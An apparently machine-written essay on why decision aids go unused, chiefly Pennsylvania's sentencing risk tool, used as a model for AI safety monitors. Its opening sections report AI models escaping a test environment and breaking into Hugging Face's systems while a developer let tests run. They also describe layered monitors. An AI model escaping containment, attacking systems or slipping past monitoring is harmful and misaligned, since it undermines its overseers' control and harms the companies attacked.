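# Organisational resistance to an algorithmic sentencing tool as a model for why AI oversight aids go unused

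## Decision aids, oversight aids and what it means not to use them

A decision aid gives a person a score, label, warning or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Courts use decision aids to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, doctors use them to choose a treatment, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use them to catch dangerous behaviour in their own systems. Organisations sometimes spend money and effort installing such a tool and then make much the same decisions as before. Pruss found in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) that criminal judges in Pennsylvania almost entirely ignored a risk assessment tool that the state's courts introduced in 2020. AI companies can ignore warnings too. In late May 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, saw models escaping their closed test environment and let the test run, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI says earlier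 signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

This is puzzling because an organisation that pays for a tool should have some reason to use it. Pruss argues that the causes lie in the organisation rather than in people's distrust of machines. They are local norms, changes that the tool's makers had made to meet objections, and poor information about the tool. If similar causes operate where people oversee AI systems, some warnings about those systems will have no effect, however good the software that produces them.

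### Aids for overseeing AI

An oversight aid is a decision aid whose subject is an AI system. One common type is the safety monitor, which is software, often itself an AI model, that reads an AI system's activity and flags what looks dangerous. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitor that starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Because the sequence ends with people, the monitor is a decision aid, and its value depends on what they do. They see very little of the traffic. IT Brief UK reported OpenAI's figures for five months of monitoring its internal coding agents, in which tens of millions of sessions produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or fewer than one per ten thousand sessions. Staff had provoked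 many of these alerts on purpose to test the company's defences.

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, usually before release. In July 2026 OpenAI was running routine evaluations of how well an unreleased research model could attack computer systems, and had switched off certain safeguards so the results would reflect the model's true ability. Outside organisations run evaluations too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

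A system card is a developer's report on a model's evaluation results and safeguards. The one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 showed how the model answered some dangerous requests before and after safety training. A system card can help a hospital or bank choose a model, but it usually appears after the developer has decided to release the model. A monitor's alert, by contrast, may concern something happening at that moment. The two aids therefore give information to different people, who have different amounts of time to act on it.

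### Four things that can happen to an output

Suppose that an aid has produced an output that bears on a decision. The decision maker may never see it, because the alert went to an inbox that nobody opens. Or she sees it and passes over it: she glances at the label and carries on without asking what it implies, perhaps because she cannot tell what it means. She may also consider it and override it, which is to say that she weighs the output and decides against it. Or she follows it without checking, which researchers call over-reliance or automation bias. (There is also the case that everyone hopes for, in which she checks the output, finds that it holds up and follows it.)

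Only the first two are clear neglect, and this section calls them "non-use". The output has no effect on the decision because the decision maker did not see it, did not understand it or set it aside without weighing it. An override may be a mistake, but the decision maker has at least considered the output. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around the American pretrial system, which handles defendants between arrest and trial. Pretrial officers in Virginia may override a tool's recommendation to release or detain a defendant if they see aggravating or mitigating circumstances, but they must give the court a written reason. The effects of overrides vary. Riley cites research in which judges' overrides put Black or older defendants at a disadvantage, and other research in which child welfare workers' overrides made decisions more accurate.

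Riley also found officers who influenced the score before anyone read it. One had to record whether defendants worked at least 20 hours a week, and he counted any job that filled the hours, even if the defendant paid no tax on the income. Riley calls this an override too, though it is very different from reading an output and deciding against it. The officer leaves no written reason, and the judge who receives the recommendation cannot tell that it happened.

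Non-use is hard to measure because the record of decisions often looks the same whether or not anyone used the aid. A doctor may consult a clinical guideline (a published recommendation on treatment), judge correctly that it does not fit the patient, and do something else. *Beyond the threshold*, which discusses guidelines and decision software in medicine, warns that a study that counts only adherence will record this as a failure to adopt the guideline. The opposite error is equally easy. If a monitor flags one session in a hundred, a reviewer who never opens the alerts and lets every session run will make decisions that match the monitor's output 99 times in 100. Agreement between aid and decision is therefore poor evidence that anyone used the aid. A log of who opened what, a written reason, or interviews would be better evidence.

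Pruss criticises many studies for assuming, with no empirical basis, that judges, police officers and other officials will rely uncritically on predictive tools. The assumption matters in practice because the remedies for over-reliance and non-use conflict. An organisation that fears over-reliance may make the tool's output less prominent or withhold the number behind it, which makes things worse if staff were already ignoring the tool.

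### From output to effect

Between a danger and a changed decision lie five steps. The aid has to produce a warning, and the organisation has to deliver it to someone who can act on it. That person has to notice it among everything else on the screen, understand what it refers to and how serious it is, and then act on it. Each step requires the one before, so the probability that a danger leads to action is a product:

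P(effect) = P(produced) × P(delivered | produced) × P(noticed | delivered) × P(understood | noticed) × P(acted on | understood)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, the term for understanding is the share of *noticed* warnings that people understand. A survey of how many employees could interpret an alert would give a different number, because the employees who notice alerts may well be the specialists.

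If each of the five steps succeeds with probability 0.9, the product is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the system misses its purpose about four times in ten. If any one step falls to 0.1 and the others stay at 0.9, the product falls to about 0.066. These figures are illustrative and describe no real system, but whatever the figures, the right remedy depends heavily on which step is weak, even though the product does not. Suppose delivery is the step at 0.1. Improving the monitor's detection rate raises only the first factor, so even a perfect monitor that catches every danger would raise the product only from 0.066 to 0.073, whereas raising delivery to 0.5 would bring it to 0.33.

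The ideal value of the last factor may be below 1, because some warnings are false alarms, and a good reviewer will understand them and rightly decline to act. The formula assumes that the danger is real, in which case failing to act is a loss, but in practice the reviewer does not know which dangers are real. At best, she knows the aid's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct.

Medical researchers have worked with chains like this for decades. Pathman's 1996 model has four steps: a doctor becomes aware of a guideline, agrees with it, adopts it and adheres to it. (In the five steps above, agreement falls under acting.) Mickan, Burls and Glasziou (2011), in *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*, reviewed 11 studies covering 29 recommendations and found losses at every step, with a median adherence of 34%. If doctors passed each of the four steps about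 76% of the time, they would still follow only about a third of the advice. In the review, the largest drop for drug recommendations came between adoption and adherence, while for recommendations on medical management it came between awareness and agreement.

Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, use a longer version, a "leaky pipe" of seven steps that starts with the clinician's awareness of the research and ends with the patient keeping to the treatment. The number of steps is partly a matter of taste. Being able to observe them separately is more important, and it is hard. *Design Process and Utilization of a Novel Clinical Decision Support System* applies Pathman's model to software for treating nerve pain. It relies on a questionnaire for awareness, agreement and adoption, and treats only adherence as something to observe directly. People's reports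 of their own awareness and intentions are weaker evidence than a record of what they did.

Advice sometimes goes unused for mundane reasons, without anyone having rejected it. *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines* mentions doctors who do not know that a guideline exists, do not know where to find it, or give up when they meet a registration page, a fee or a text too long to read during a working day.

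### Discretion and decoupling

The chain shows where a warning can get lost, but not why an organisation would leave the problem unfixed. Two older ideas from the study of organisations help explain this.

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is about public servants who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges. Lipsky argues that their decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A legislature may order courts to consider a risk score, but the policy a defendant experiences is what the judge does. Rules and occupational norms constrain these workers. But they have too many cases and too few resources, so they develop routines for handling cases in bulk, and a new tool has to fit into those routines.

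Like Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats, an engineer who reviews alerts at an AI company has discretion and too little time, although she is not a public servant and does not meet the people her decisions affect. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* raises a long-standing objection to Lipsky, that he pays too little attention to managers, who have considerable discretion themselves and shape the conditions in which front-line staff exercise theirs. The objection is stronger for AI developers, because senior people there decide whether to release a model.

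Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, bear more directly on why an organisation would buy a tool and not use it. They argue that organisations adopt many procedures and techniques because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Of such techniques they write, "Their use displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence." An organisation gets this benefit by adopting the technique, whether or not it improves the work. Rules written for general approval often fit particular jobs badly, so enforcing them would cause conflict and expose inconsistencies. Organisations avoid this by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while letting daily work go on unchanged. Decoupling does not require cynicism, since in Meyer and Rowan's account people in these organisations assume in good faith that everyone else is doing their job properly.

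They expect decoupling to be weaker where outsiders can easily judge the output. Customers can inspect a car, so a carmaker that neglects its production line will get complaints, but the output of a school or a research unit is harder to appraise. By this reasoning, an AI developer might manage coding performance tightly, because customers quickly find out whether a model writes good code, while its safety work is decoupled. A safety process that does nothing can look the same as one that works until something goes wrong.

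Evidence could contradict one claim in the theory, although the theory can seem to fit any case because any unused tool can be called a ceremony after the fact. Meyer and Rowan say that decoupled organisations avoid data on their own technical performance, and give the example of hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates. A decoupled AI company would therefore count its alerts but not the decisions they changed. A company that tracked those decisions, and altered its process when the number was low, would be a counterexample.

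### Rival explanations

A single ignored warning could have any of several causes, but the pattern across many warnings can distinguish them. If local norms decide whether people consult an aid, two teams with the same aid will use it differently, in line with habits they had before the aid arrived. If the cause is that the aid's makers cut it back to answer objections, the same people will use it less after those changes. If the cause is that information about the aid has spread poorly, the people who ignore it will be unaware of it or misunderstand it, and informing them will change what they do.

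Three rivals predict something else.

- **Individual distrust.** Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for a person's reluctance to follow an algorithm, often after seeing it make mistakes. On this account use should vary between people in the same office according to their opinion of algorithms, and enthusiasts should use the aid.
- **Commercial pressure.** People may receive a warning, understand it, believe it and go ahead because stopping would cost too much. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces a *New York Times* account of two OpenAI employees who told executives that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to come out on time. That warning came from people and not from software, so it is evidence of the pressure and not of an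 unused aid. If pressure is the main cause, staff will act on warnings that are cheap to heed and neglect the expensive ones, above all near a release date.
- **Reasonable disregard of a poor tool.** If one alert in 50 is correct and each takes half an hour to check, a reviewer spends 25 hours for every real problem she finds. For a minor problem she would be right to stop looking. Here use should follow quality, and people should come back when precision improves.

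Reasonable disregard is the hardest of the three to separate from an organisational explanation, because both can be true at once. An organisation may remove a tool's useful parts to satisfy critics. Staff then reasonably ignore it because it no longer helps them. To distinguish this case from a tool that was poor from the start, we need to know what the tool offered before the changes and whether anyone used it then.

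## The Pennsylvania sentencing tool and the judges who ignored it

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the tool in 2010, when the state's prison population was rising. Lawmakers wanted courts to find offenders who posed little threat and could receive a sentence other than prison. They assigned its development to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, the state agency that writes sentencing guidelines. The commission published five proposals between 2015 and 2019 and met heavy opposition. It adopted the tool in September 2019 by seven votes to two, as WITF reported in *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019), and courts had to use it from July 2020.

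### What the tool calculates and what the judge sees

The Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument is a points table. The Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.2* lists seven inputs: age, gender, number of prior convictions, types of offence in those convictions, type of current offence, whether there are several current convictions, and any juvenile record. The commission chose them by studying 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, and weighted each input by how strongly it correlated with reoffending. Software takes the data from court and commission records and adds up the points, for a total between 0 and 18. Pruss reports that people under 21 get 5 points and people over 49 get none. Men get 1 point and women none, according to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019).

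The Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.1* divides the totals into three bands. A score below 5 is low risk (about 18% of offenders), 5 to 11 is typical (78%), and 12 or more is high (4%). The rule defines reoffending as committing a felony or misdemeanour in Pennsylvania that leads to an arrest within three years and then to a conviction. The three years run from release, or from sentencing if the offender serves the sentence in the community. Being under 21 adds 5 points, so nobody that young can be low risk, whatever their record.

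The judge does not see the defendant's score or risk band. Under Section 305.5 of the Pennsylvania Code, the guideline form that judges receive at sentencing says "Additional Information Recommended" if the defendant is low or high risk. For typical defendants, the commission makes no recommendation. Pruss gives the two outputs as "Additional Information" and "NA". The same label covers the defendants least and most likely to reoffend. Going by the size of the bands, 18 of every 22 defendants who get the label are low risk, so a judge who read it as a warning of high risk would be wrong about four times in five. One judge told Pruss that the label might raise concern about how dangerous a defendant was, because people know that it comes from a risk tool.

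Students at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the tool for the commission in 2019 and found that 16% of the people in the low band reoffended, compared with about a third of offenders overall. The high band was much less reliable, since 48% of the people in it did not reoffend. The students advised the commission to use only the low band. The commission kept both but raised the threshold for high risk from 10 points to 12 to make that band more accurate.

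### From the label to the sentence

The commission wanted the label to affect sentences indirectly, by prompting the judge to order a pre-sentence report, in which the county probation department describes the offence and the defendant's character. Ideally the report would also cover the problems behind the offending, such as addiction, and how the defendant might respond to treatment. The judge could then consider an alternative such as a boot camp, a specialised treatment court or supervision in the community.

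The law put little pressure on judges to follow this route. The Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.3* requires courts to use the tool to identify cases, and requires the judge to record whether the court received and considered additional information. But she has to consider the information only if someone provides it, and the Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.4* has it go to the court "if prepared". The recommendation to obtain it is advisory. A judge could ignore the label, order nothing, record that she had received nothing, and comply with the rule. (It is also unclear how often she had much to decide. Pruss describes the tool as covering trials and "open" pleas, in which the defendant pleads guilty without an agreed sentence. The 2019 draft excluded negotiated pleas, but the adopted rule does not.)

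The tool failed at the step where it was meant to prompt judges to order a report. Before it arrived, judges ordered reports in fewer than a third of cases, at rates that varied greatly by county. The judges in Pruss's study ordered one for every trial case, or only for the more serious cases, or almost never, and none of them wanted to change. The tool's label prompted them to do something they already did or had decided against.

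Sentences might have stayed the same even if judges had ordered more reports. Nearly half of the judges did not find the reports helpful. In many counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous, the reports contain information that a judge can get by talking to the defendant. Judges told Pruss that a report had never dramatically changed their mind about a sentence, even when it included a detailed risk assessment. In rare exceptions, such as when a defendant's criminal record was very old, the defendant's background might persuade a judge to go below the guidelines.

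A report can also take 60 days or longer to prepare, and a low-risk defendant, who often faces only a minor sentence, may spend that time in jail. One judge refused to let a defendant "sit 8 more weeks in jail because some computer program said so". Most defendants with the label were low risk, so this problem was common. Ignoring the label was probably the better decision when the defendant was in jail awaiting a short sentence.

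The probation departments had their own reasons to hope that judges would ignore the tool. In 2019 the commission expected it to recommend assessments in about 9,750 cases a year. The commission calculated that counties could limit the extra work to 11% if they moved the assessments they already did after sentencing to before it. Probation officers objected that their departments were already overwhelmed, and the state gave them no extra money. One officer told Pruss that they had feared "a flood of cases", which "thankfully" never came. This corroborates the evidence that judges ignored the tool, because probation officers write the reports and would have noticed if judges had started ordering more of them.

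### What Pruss asked and what she heard

Pruss interviewed 15 of the 86 criminal judges she approached (about 17%): five in Philadelphia, four in Allegheny County, and two each in Dauphin, Delaware and York. The interviews were semi-structured, with prepared topics and room for follow-up questions, and half of them lasted 50 minutes or more. She also had looser conversations with three probation officers and four current or former members of the commission's staff. That makes 22 people, although Pruss reports 23 in her abstract. She checked their accounts against courthouse visits, public testimony and recordings of the commission's meetings.

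Almost all the judges said they did not use the tool. Two said they consulted it regularly, but neither could recall a case in which it had affected a decision to order a report. Pruss was hearing the same answer by her third interview in Philadelphia and Allegheny. She expected use to differ in the smaller counties, where politics and ordering habits were different, but judges there gave the same answer. The commission's own 2021 analysis also found no change in ordering rates after the tool was introduced.

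The judges' reasons varied much more. The most common was that they did not find the tool useful, and five called it "useless" or "worthless". Over half named something they would rather have had, such as evidence on how different sentences affect reoffending, or an explanation of how the tool reached its result. "Show me the math," one said. Many did not know what the tool did or where on the form to find the label. One judge did not believe the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. All but two of the judges had at least one misconception about the tool.

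Pruss calls this behaviour resistance, but "non-use" is more accurate because it also covers judges who have never heard of the tool. A judge who ignores the label because they think it worthless may be resisting.

### Distrust and the fear of losing discretion

Pruss considers two other explanations. Psychologists would first suggest algorithm aversion, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described in 2015. About half of the judges Pruss interviewed worried that the tool ignored the defendant's humanity, and some suspected racial bias. But these were usually secondary reasons, which came up later in the interview when she asked about other concerns. A narrow majority supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process, and most judges wanted more data than they had.

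Four of the judges were knowledgeable advocates of risk assessment, and they are the best evidence that algorithm aversion does not explain why judges seldom used the tool. Only one of the four claimed to consult the commission's tool regularly, and it had never changed that judge's decisions about reports. Some of the advocates worked in counties where pre-sentence reports already included a much more detailed assessment, the Ohio Risk Assessment System. A self-described "cheerleader" for such tools liked the commission's but preferred the county's, which was "shinier and faster". General distrust of algorithms cannot explain this judge's preference for one algorithm over another.

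Pruss gives too much weight to the order in which the doubts came up. Her interview guide put questions about the tool's introduction and use before those about risk assessment in general, so general doubts would tend to come up late regardless of their importance. A better reason to think algorithm aversion played a small part is that the judges never saw the tool's prediction about a defendant, so they could not see it turn out wrong. At most they could hear about its errors from others, as one judge did from the Carnegie Mellon review.

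The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin offered a different explanation in 2020. Brayne had studied police officers in Los Angeles who worked with crime-prediction software, and Christin had studied prosecutors and judges with a pretrial risk tool. In both places, professionals dragged their feet or spoiled the data because they feared that the software would limit their discretion and let managers watch them. On this account, a tool's accuracy has little effect on whether professionals resist it.

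Pruss found some of this fear in Pennsylvania, especially in Philadelphia. One judge said within ten seconds of starting the conversation that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But nobody was using the tool to monitor judges' work, and few judges opposed the sentencing guidelines, which constrain them far more than an advisory note does. Pruss therefore concludes only that fear of deskilling and surveillance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. She is right to be cautious, because judges are not reliable witnesses on this point. Nine of them volunteered that judges don't like being told what to do, but attributed this to other judges.

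Neither explanation applies to the judges who did not know the tool existed, because they had no opinion of its accuracy and no reason to fear it.

### How the three causes worked together

The organisational causes Pruss identifies reinforced one another. Years of objections led the commission to take the score off the form and leave only a label prompting judges to seek more information. The tool could then affect sentences only by leading judges to order reports, and local habit already determined whether they did. Judges therefore had little reason to learn what the label meant, and the commission's training, which the pandemic disrupted, did not make up for that. Judges who had never noticed the label were also unlikely to ask the commission for a better one.

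Fixing only one cause might have achieved very little. Even if every judge had known exactly what the label meant, they might not have acted on it. The closest evidence comes from the two judges who consulted it regularly, and they could not recall acting on it. If judges had been willing to order a report whenever they saw the label, many would have waited two months for information the defendant could have given them in court.

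Restoring the score to the form looks more promising, because judges could then have used it without ordering a report. But Pruss cites research on tools in other states that influenced decisions more directly, and their effects were mostly small and tended to fade. In Kentucky, judges set aside a pretrial tool's recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and the tool did not increase releases overall. Pennsylvania's judges may therefore have made little use of the original design too. No one can check, because the commission changed the tool before launch and no court ever used the earlier versions. It is therefore unclear how much of the non-use was a reasonable response to a tool that would have been poor anyway.

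### How much the interviews can support

Fifteen judges are a small sample. Even if Pruss had drawn them at random and found none whose decisions the tool had changed, it could still have changed the decisions of up to about 18% of the state's judges, at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample also wasn't random, because judges chose whether to answer her and some then put her in touch with colleagues.

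Pruss argues that this strengthens her conclusion, because judges who agree to discuss risk assessment probably know more about it than most, and even they ignored the tool. Some judges said they declined because they were unfamiliar with it, which supports her argument. But the invitation may have attracted judges with complaints and missed those who glance at the label, occasionally order a report because of it, and have little to say on the subject.

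The commission's figures are valuable because they do not depend on who agreed to talk, but they could miss a small effect. About 22% of offenders receive the label, and judges were already ordering reports in somewhat under a third of cases. If those orders were spread evenly, full compliance with the label would have raised the ordering rate by about 15 percentage points, which would have been obvious. If only 18% of judges had complied, the rate would have risen by about 3 points, and the pandemic's disruption of the courts could easily have hidden that. There is therefore strong evidence that the tool failed to do what the commission intended, but weaker evidence that it never influenced anyone.

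The pandemic also makes it hard to judge how much poor information contributed to judges not using the tool. Commission staff told Pruss that the pandemic had derailed their campaign to publicise it. Some of the judges' ignorance may be due to bad timing, and a launch in an ordinary year might have gone better. Pruss studied only one launch in one state, so she had no other launch to compare it with.

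Pruss is open about her politics. She has campaigned against the use of technology in policing and prisons, and she ends her paper by arguing for the abolition of risk assessment instruments. She paid two members of the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, a group that had testified against the tool, to advise on her questions. Someone with these views might be quick to find such a tool useless, but one of her advisers had expected judges to rely on it and lose sight of the person in front of them. Pruss found nearly the opposite, and her finding agrees with the commission's data.

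A more serious limit is that her evidence cannot show which of the three causes mattered most. Every judge had the same label and the same launch, so she could not compare them with judges who saw a score or had good training. Only local habits varied, and judges ignored the tool whether they always ordered reports or almost never did. If differences in local habit had decided who used the tool, some counties should have used it more than others. Habits seem to have mattered because judges were settled in them, regardless of what each habit was.

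### The tool since 2021

The tool is apparently still in force. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing listed it on its website in September 2026, with a start date of July 2020. According to FindLaw, the statute requiring it was still law in January 2025.

Newer evidence about the tool's use is scarce, and the latest known figures are still those of 2021. The Pennsylvania Code requires the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to analyse the tool's impact after the first year and to revalidate it every three years. The commission's *Reports and Publications* lists an undated revalidation report. Revalidation checks whether a risk score still predicts reoffending, which it can do even if nobody reads it. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) studies the public testimony from the years of drafting, not what judges did afterwards.

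Meyer and Rowan would not have expected even those figures to exist, since in their theory an organisation avoids finding out whether its ceremonial procedures work. The commission did find out but kept the tool, probably because a 2010 law says it "shall adopt" a risk assessment instrument. The commission meets this mandate whether or not judges use the tool, and its staff told Pruss that they had to carry out the mandate despite the criticism.

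## How local norms decide whether an aid is consulted

Some of the Pennsylvania judges always ordered pre-sentence reports, some ordered them only for serious cases, and some almost never did. Pruss attributes these settled habits to county-level norms, meaning shared and mostly unwritten expectations about how people in a workplace do the job. Pruss argues that an algorithm aimed at a settled habit is unlikely to change it, however accurate the algorithm is.

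### Why accuracy makes little difference

A simple calculation shows why a better tool might not help. Suppose that looking at an aid's output costs *c* in time and attention, that the output has a probability *p* of changing the decision, and that a changed decision is better by *g* on average. Looking is worthwhile only if

p × g > c

A judge who orders a report for every trial case has a *p* of zero, because the label can only recommend what she will do anyway. For a judge who almost never orders one, *p* is close to zero. A more accurate tool would raise *g*, but the product of *p* and *g* would stay at or near zero. Accuracy might eventually persuade a judge to drop her rule, but she would have to follow the output for a while to learn how accurate it was, and she has no reason to start while she keeps the rule.

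The judges who ordered reports only in serious cases did distinguish between cases, but by seriousness rather than by the likelihood of reoffending, which the tool used. Most defendants with the label were low risk and often faced minor sentences, so the label mostly appeared in cases where these judges thought a report was not worth the trouble.

Judges ordered reports according to how useful they found them, and the contents of the reports vary by county. In one county, the probation officer recommends a specific sentence. The Carnegie Mellon students who reviewed the tool in 2019 knew that counties ordered reports at different rates. Assuming that every judge would follow the tool, they projected that the rates would become more alike, but the rates did not change.

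The weak point in this account is that it attributes the habits to counties. Pruss reports them judge by judge, and in three of her five counties she interviewed only two judges. Colleagues in the same courthouse may have had different habits, which would make the norm personal rather than local.

### Partial use in Virginia

Virginia is a good comparison because judges there responded to a risk tool to some extent. Since July 2002, courts across the state have had to score people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences if they have no violent record and the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the scoring form and, if the score is below a cutoff, ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" directly beneath the recommended sentence. The alternative may be probation or treatment, or a short jail term for someone who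 would otherwise go to prison.

In the year to June 2016, 42% of the 3,396 defendants who scored as low risk received an alternative sentence, compared with 23% of those who scored above the cutoff. The rate for low-risk defendants ranged from 22% to 67% across the state's 31 judicial circuits, and from 7% to 85% across individual judges.

Some of the spread among judges is due to chance. Virginia had 161 circuit judges, so each saw about 21 low-risk defendants on average. If every judge had the same underlying rate of 42%, chance alone would have spread their observed rates from roughly 13% to 71%. The circuits averaged about 110 such defendants each, so chance would have spread their rates only from about 32% to 52%. Unequal caseloads would widen that range somewhat, but probably not to the observed 22% to 67%, which suggests that the circuits really did differ.

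Differences in how often judges used alternative sentences may not reflect different norms, however. Judges used more of them where more mental health and drug treatment was available, and in a survey of Virginia's circuit judges seven in ten rated the local alternatives "less than adequate". Some judges may therefore have had no suitable programme to send a defendant to. These figures also don't show whether the tool influenced anyone, because judges might have given the same defendants alternative sentences without it.

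Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, separated the tool's influence from the judges' own inclinations. Their first method, regression discontinuity, compares defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. These defendants are nearly alike, except that only some received the tool's recommendation, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff must come from the recommendation. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated as a result of their sentence, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

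The second method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in outcomes for eligible defendants when the tool arrived and subtracts the change over the same period for ineligible defendants. Eligible defendants were as likely overall to go to jail or prison as before, but judges had become more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high ones. If this had put the riskiest people behind bars, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Their main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. The journal version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) again reports that judges responded to the tool without any detectable gain in public safety.

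Judges also seem to have used the tool less over time. In the 2019 paper, the jump at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who received an alternative sentence fell by about ten percentage points over two decades. In Kentucky, pretrial releases rose sharply when the state required a risk tool in 2011, and again when it adopted a new one in 2013, but judges returned to their earlier habits, and by 2015 releases were below their level before the first reform.

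Virginia is a case of partial use, because the recommendation measurably affected some decisions, at least in the early years. Judges followed the recommendation in 44% of the cases where the tool advised an alternative sentence.

Virginia's tool probably did better than Pennsylvania's because it built on an existing norm. Virginia's judges kept within the sentencing guidelines about 80% of the time, and had to justify any departure in writing. The tick in the box changed what counted as keeping within the guidelines, so a judge could spare a low-risk defendant without writing a justification. Pennsylvania's label was a request for judges to order something extra. A risk score could change little once the prosecutor and defendant had agreed a specific sentence, and even in Virginia, officials told Stevenson and Doleac, the form was more likely to go missing in those cases.

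### Newsrooms and radiology departments

Christin, whose work on courts Pruss discusses, also studied web journalists. Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017) finds that courts and web newsrooms use algorithms in similar ways, although they are very different institutions. In both, she found a gap between how algorithms were meant to be used and how they were actually used, according to the Stanford News article *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*. Meyer and Rowan would call this gap decoupling.

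Her comparison makes it unlikely that the gap is specific to law, but it is weaker evidence that *local* norms cause it. If journalists and lawyers respond alike despite different habits, the cause may be something they share, such as a wish to keep control of their professional judgements. To test the effect of local norms, we need groups within one organisation that respond differently.

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months in a large American teaching hospital, watching radiologists in three departments make over 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had its own AI tool, for lung cancer, breast cancer or "bone age", a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result. In all three departments, the AI's result often differed from theirs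 and came with no explanation. Attitudes to AI were similarly positive across the departments, but only the lung radiologists regularly took the results into account.

The lung radiologists routinely scrolled back and forth through hundreds of images of the same chest because they feared missing a nodule, a small growth that may be cancer. When the AI circled a spot they had passed over, they examined it the same way and often changed their minds. When the results failed to load, one radiologist phoned a technician and put the case aside while she waited.

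The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day, in under three minutes per case. Judging whether an abnormality was dangerous was harder for them than finding it, but the tool only marked places on the image. They glanced at the marks and usually dismissed them.

The bone-age radiologists had a different problem, which was how to check the tool's answers. They compared a child's X-ray with a textbook that has one standard picture for each year of age, but the tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. They could check such an answer only by looking at the same two pictures again. In published tests, the tool had agreed with radiologists on whether a child's bone age was normal in over 95% of cases, but this did not lead them to use it.

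The study supports the idea that people use an aid when it suits the way they already work, but it cannot separate this explanation from others because the departments also had different tools, images and amounts of time. A breast radiologist with ten minutes per patient might have behaved like her colleagues in the lung department. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest time pressure as one possible cause, along with how far the tool reduces uncertainty and how much other evidence the radiologist can examine. The researchers did not have long-term results for the patients, so it is unclear whether ignoring the tools harmed anyone.

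### Changing the routine at Duke

If settled routines keep people from using an aid, changing the routine should help. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina tried this with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. Its earlier sepsis alerts had not improved patients' outcomes and had caused alarm fatigue, in which staff receive so many warnings that they stop responding. In November 2018 the hospital launched Sepsis Watch, a system built around a machine-learning model that estimates each emergency patient's risk every hour.

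*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team designed the workflow and the model together over more than two years. The emergency doctors were tired of alerts, and the team decided they might be the wrong people to receive them, so the alerts went to rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. A nurse reviews the list of patients on a tablet or phone and rings the emergency doctor about everyone who has sepsis or is at high risk of it. The doctor must confirm the diagnosis before the patient moves to the treatment list, where the nurse tracks whether each treatment step has been done.

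The nurses helped design the screens. An early version let users hide a patient for 12 hours, but the team removed this option so that every patient stayed visible. It also took care not to threaten the doctors' role. Emergency staff still made every diagnosis and gave every treatment, and the team avoided the phrase "code sepsis" because it might suggest that specialists were taking over.

Duke changed the nurses' routine much more than the doctors'. The doctors had ignored alerts on a screen, but they were used to taking calls from colleagues, and a nurse on the phone is harder to ignore. Duke may therefore have succeeded by having nurses phone in the warnings, which relied on a norm the doctors already followed.

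Sendak and colleagues report that staff took up Sepsis Watch as part of routine care, but the available numbers are weak evidence of its effect. The system was running 99.34% of the time during a six-month pilot, but that figure measures uptime rather than use. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, reports that about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another 7 were at high risk. That made about 21 patients a day to phone about, in a department with roughly 200 daily visits. The review credits Sepsis Watch with improving treatment, but the treatment rates it gives are from before the launch, so they cannot show an improvement.

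Duke's experience cannot show that the new routine made the difference either, because the hospital changed the model, the recipients and the procedure at the same time. Its leaders also had a new reason to care, since the federal government was preparing to publish how well hospitals complied with its sepsis treatment standards.

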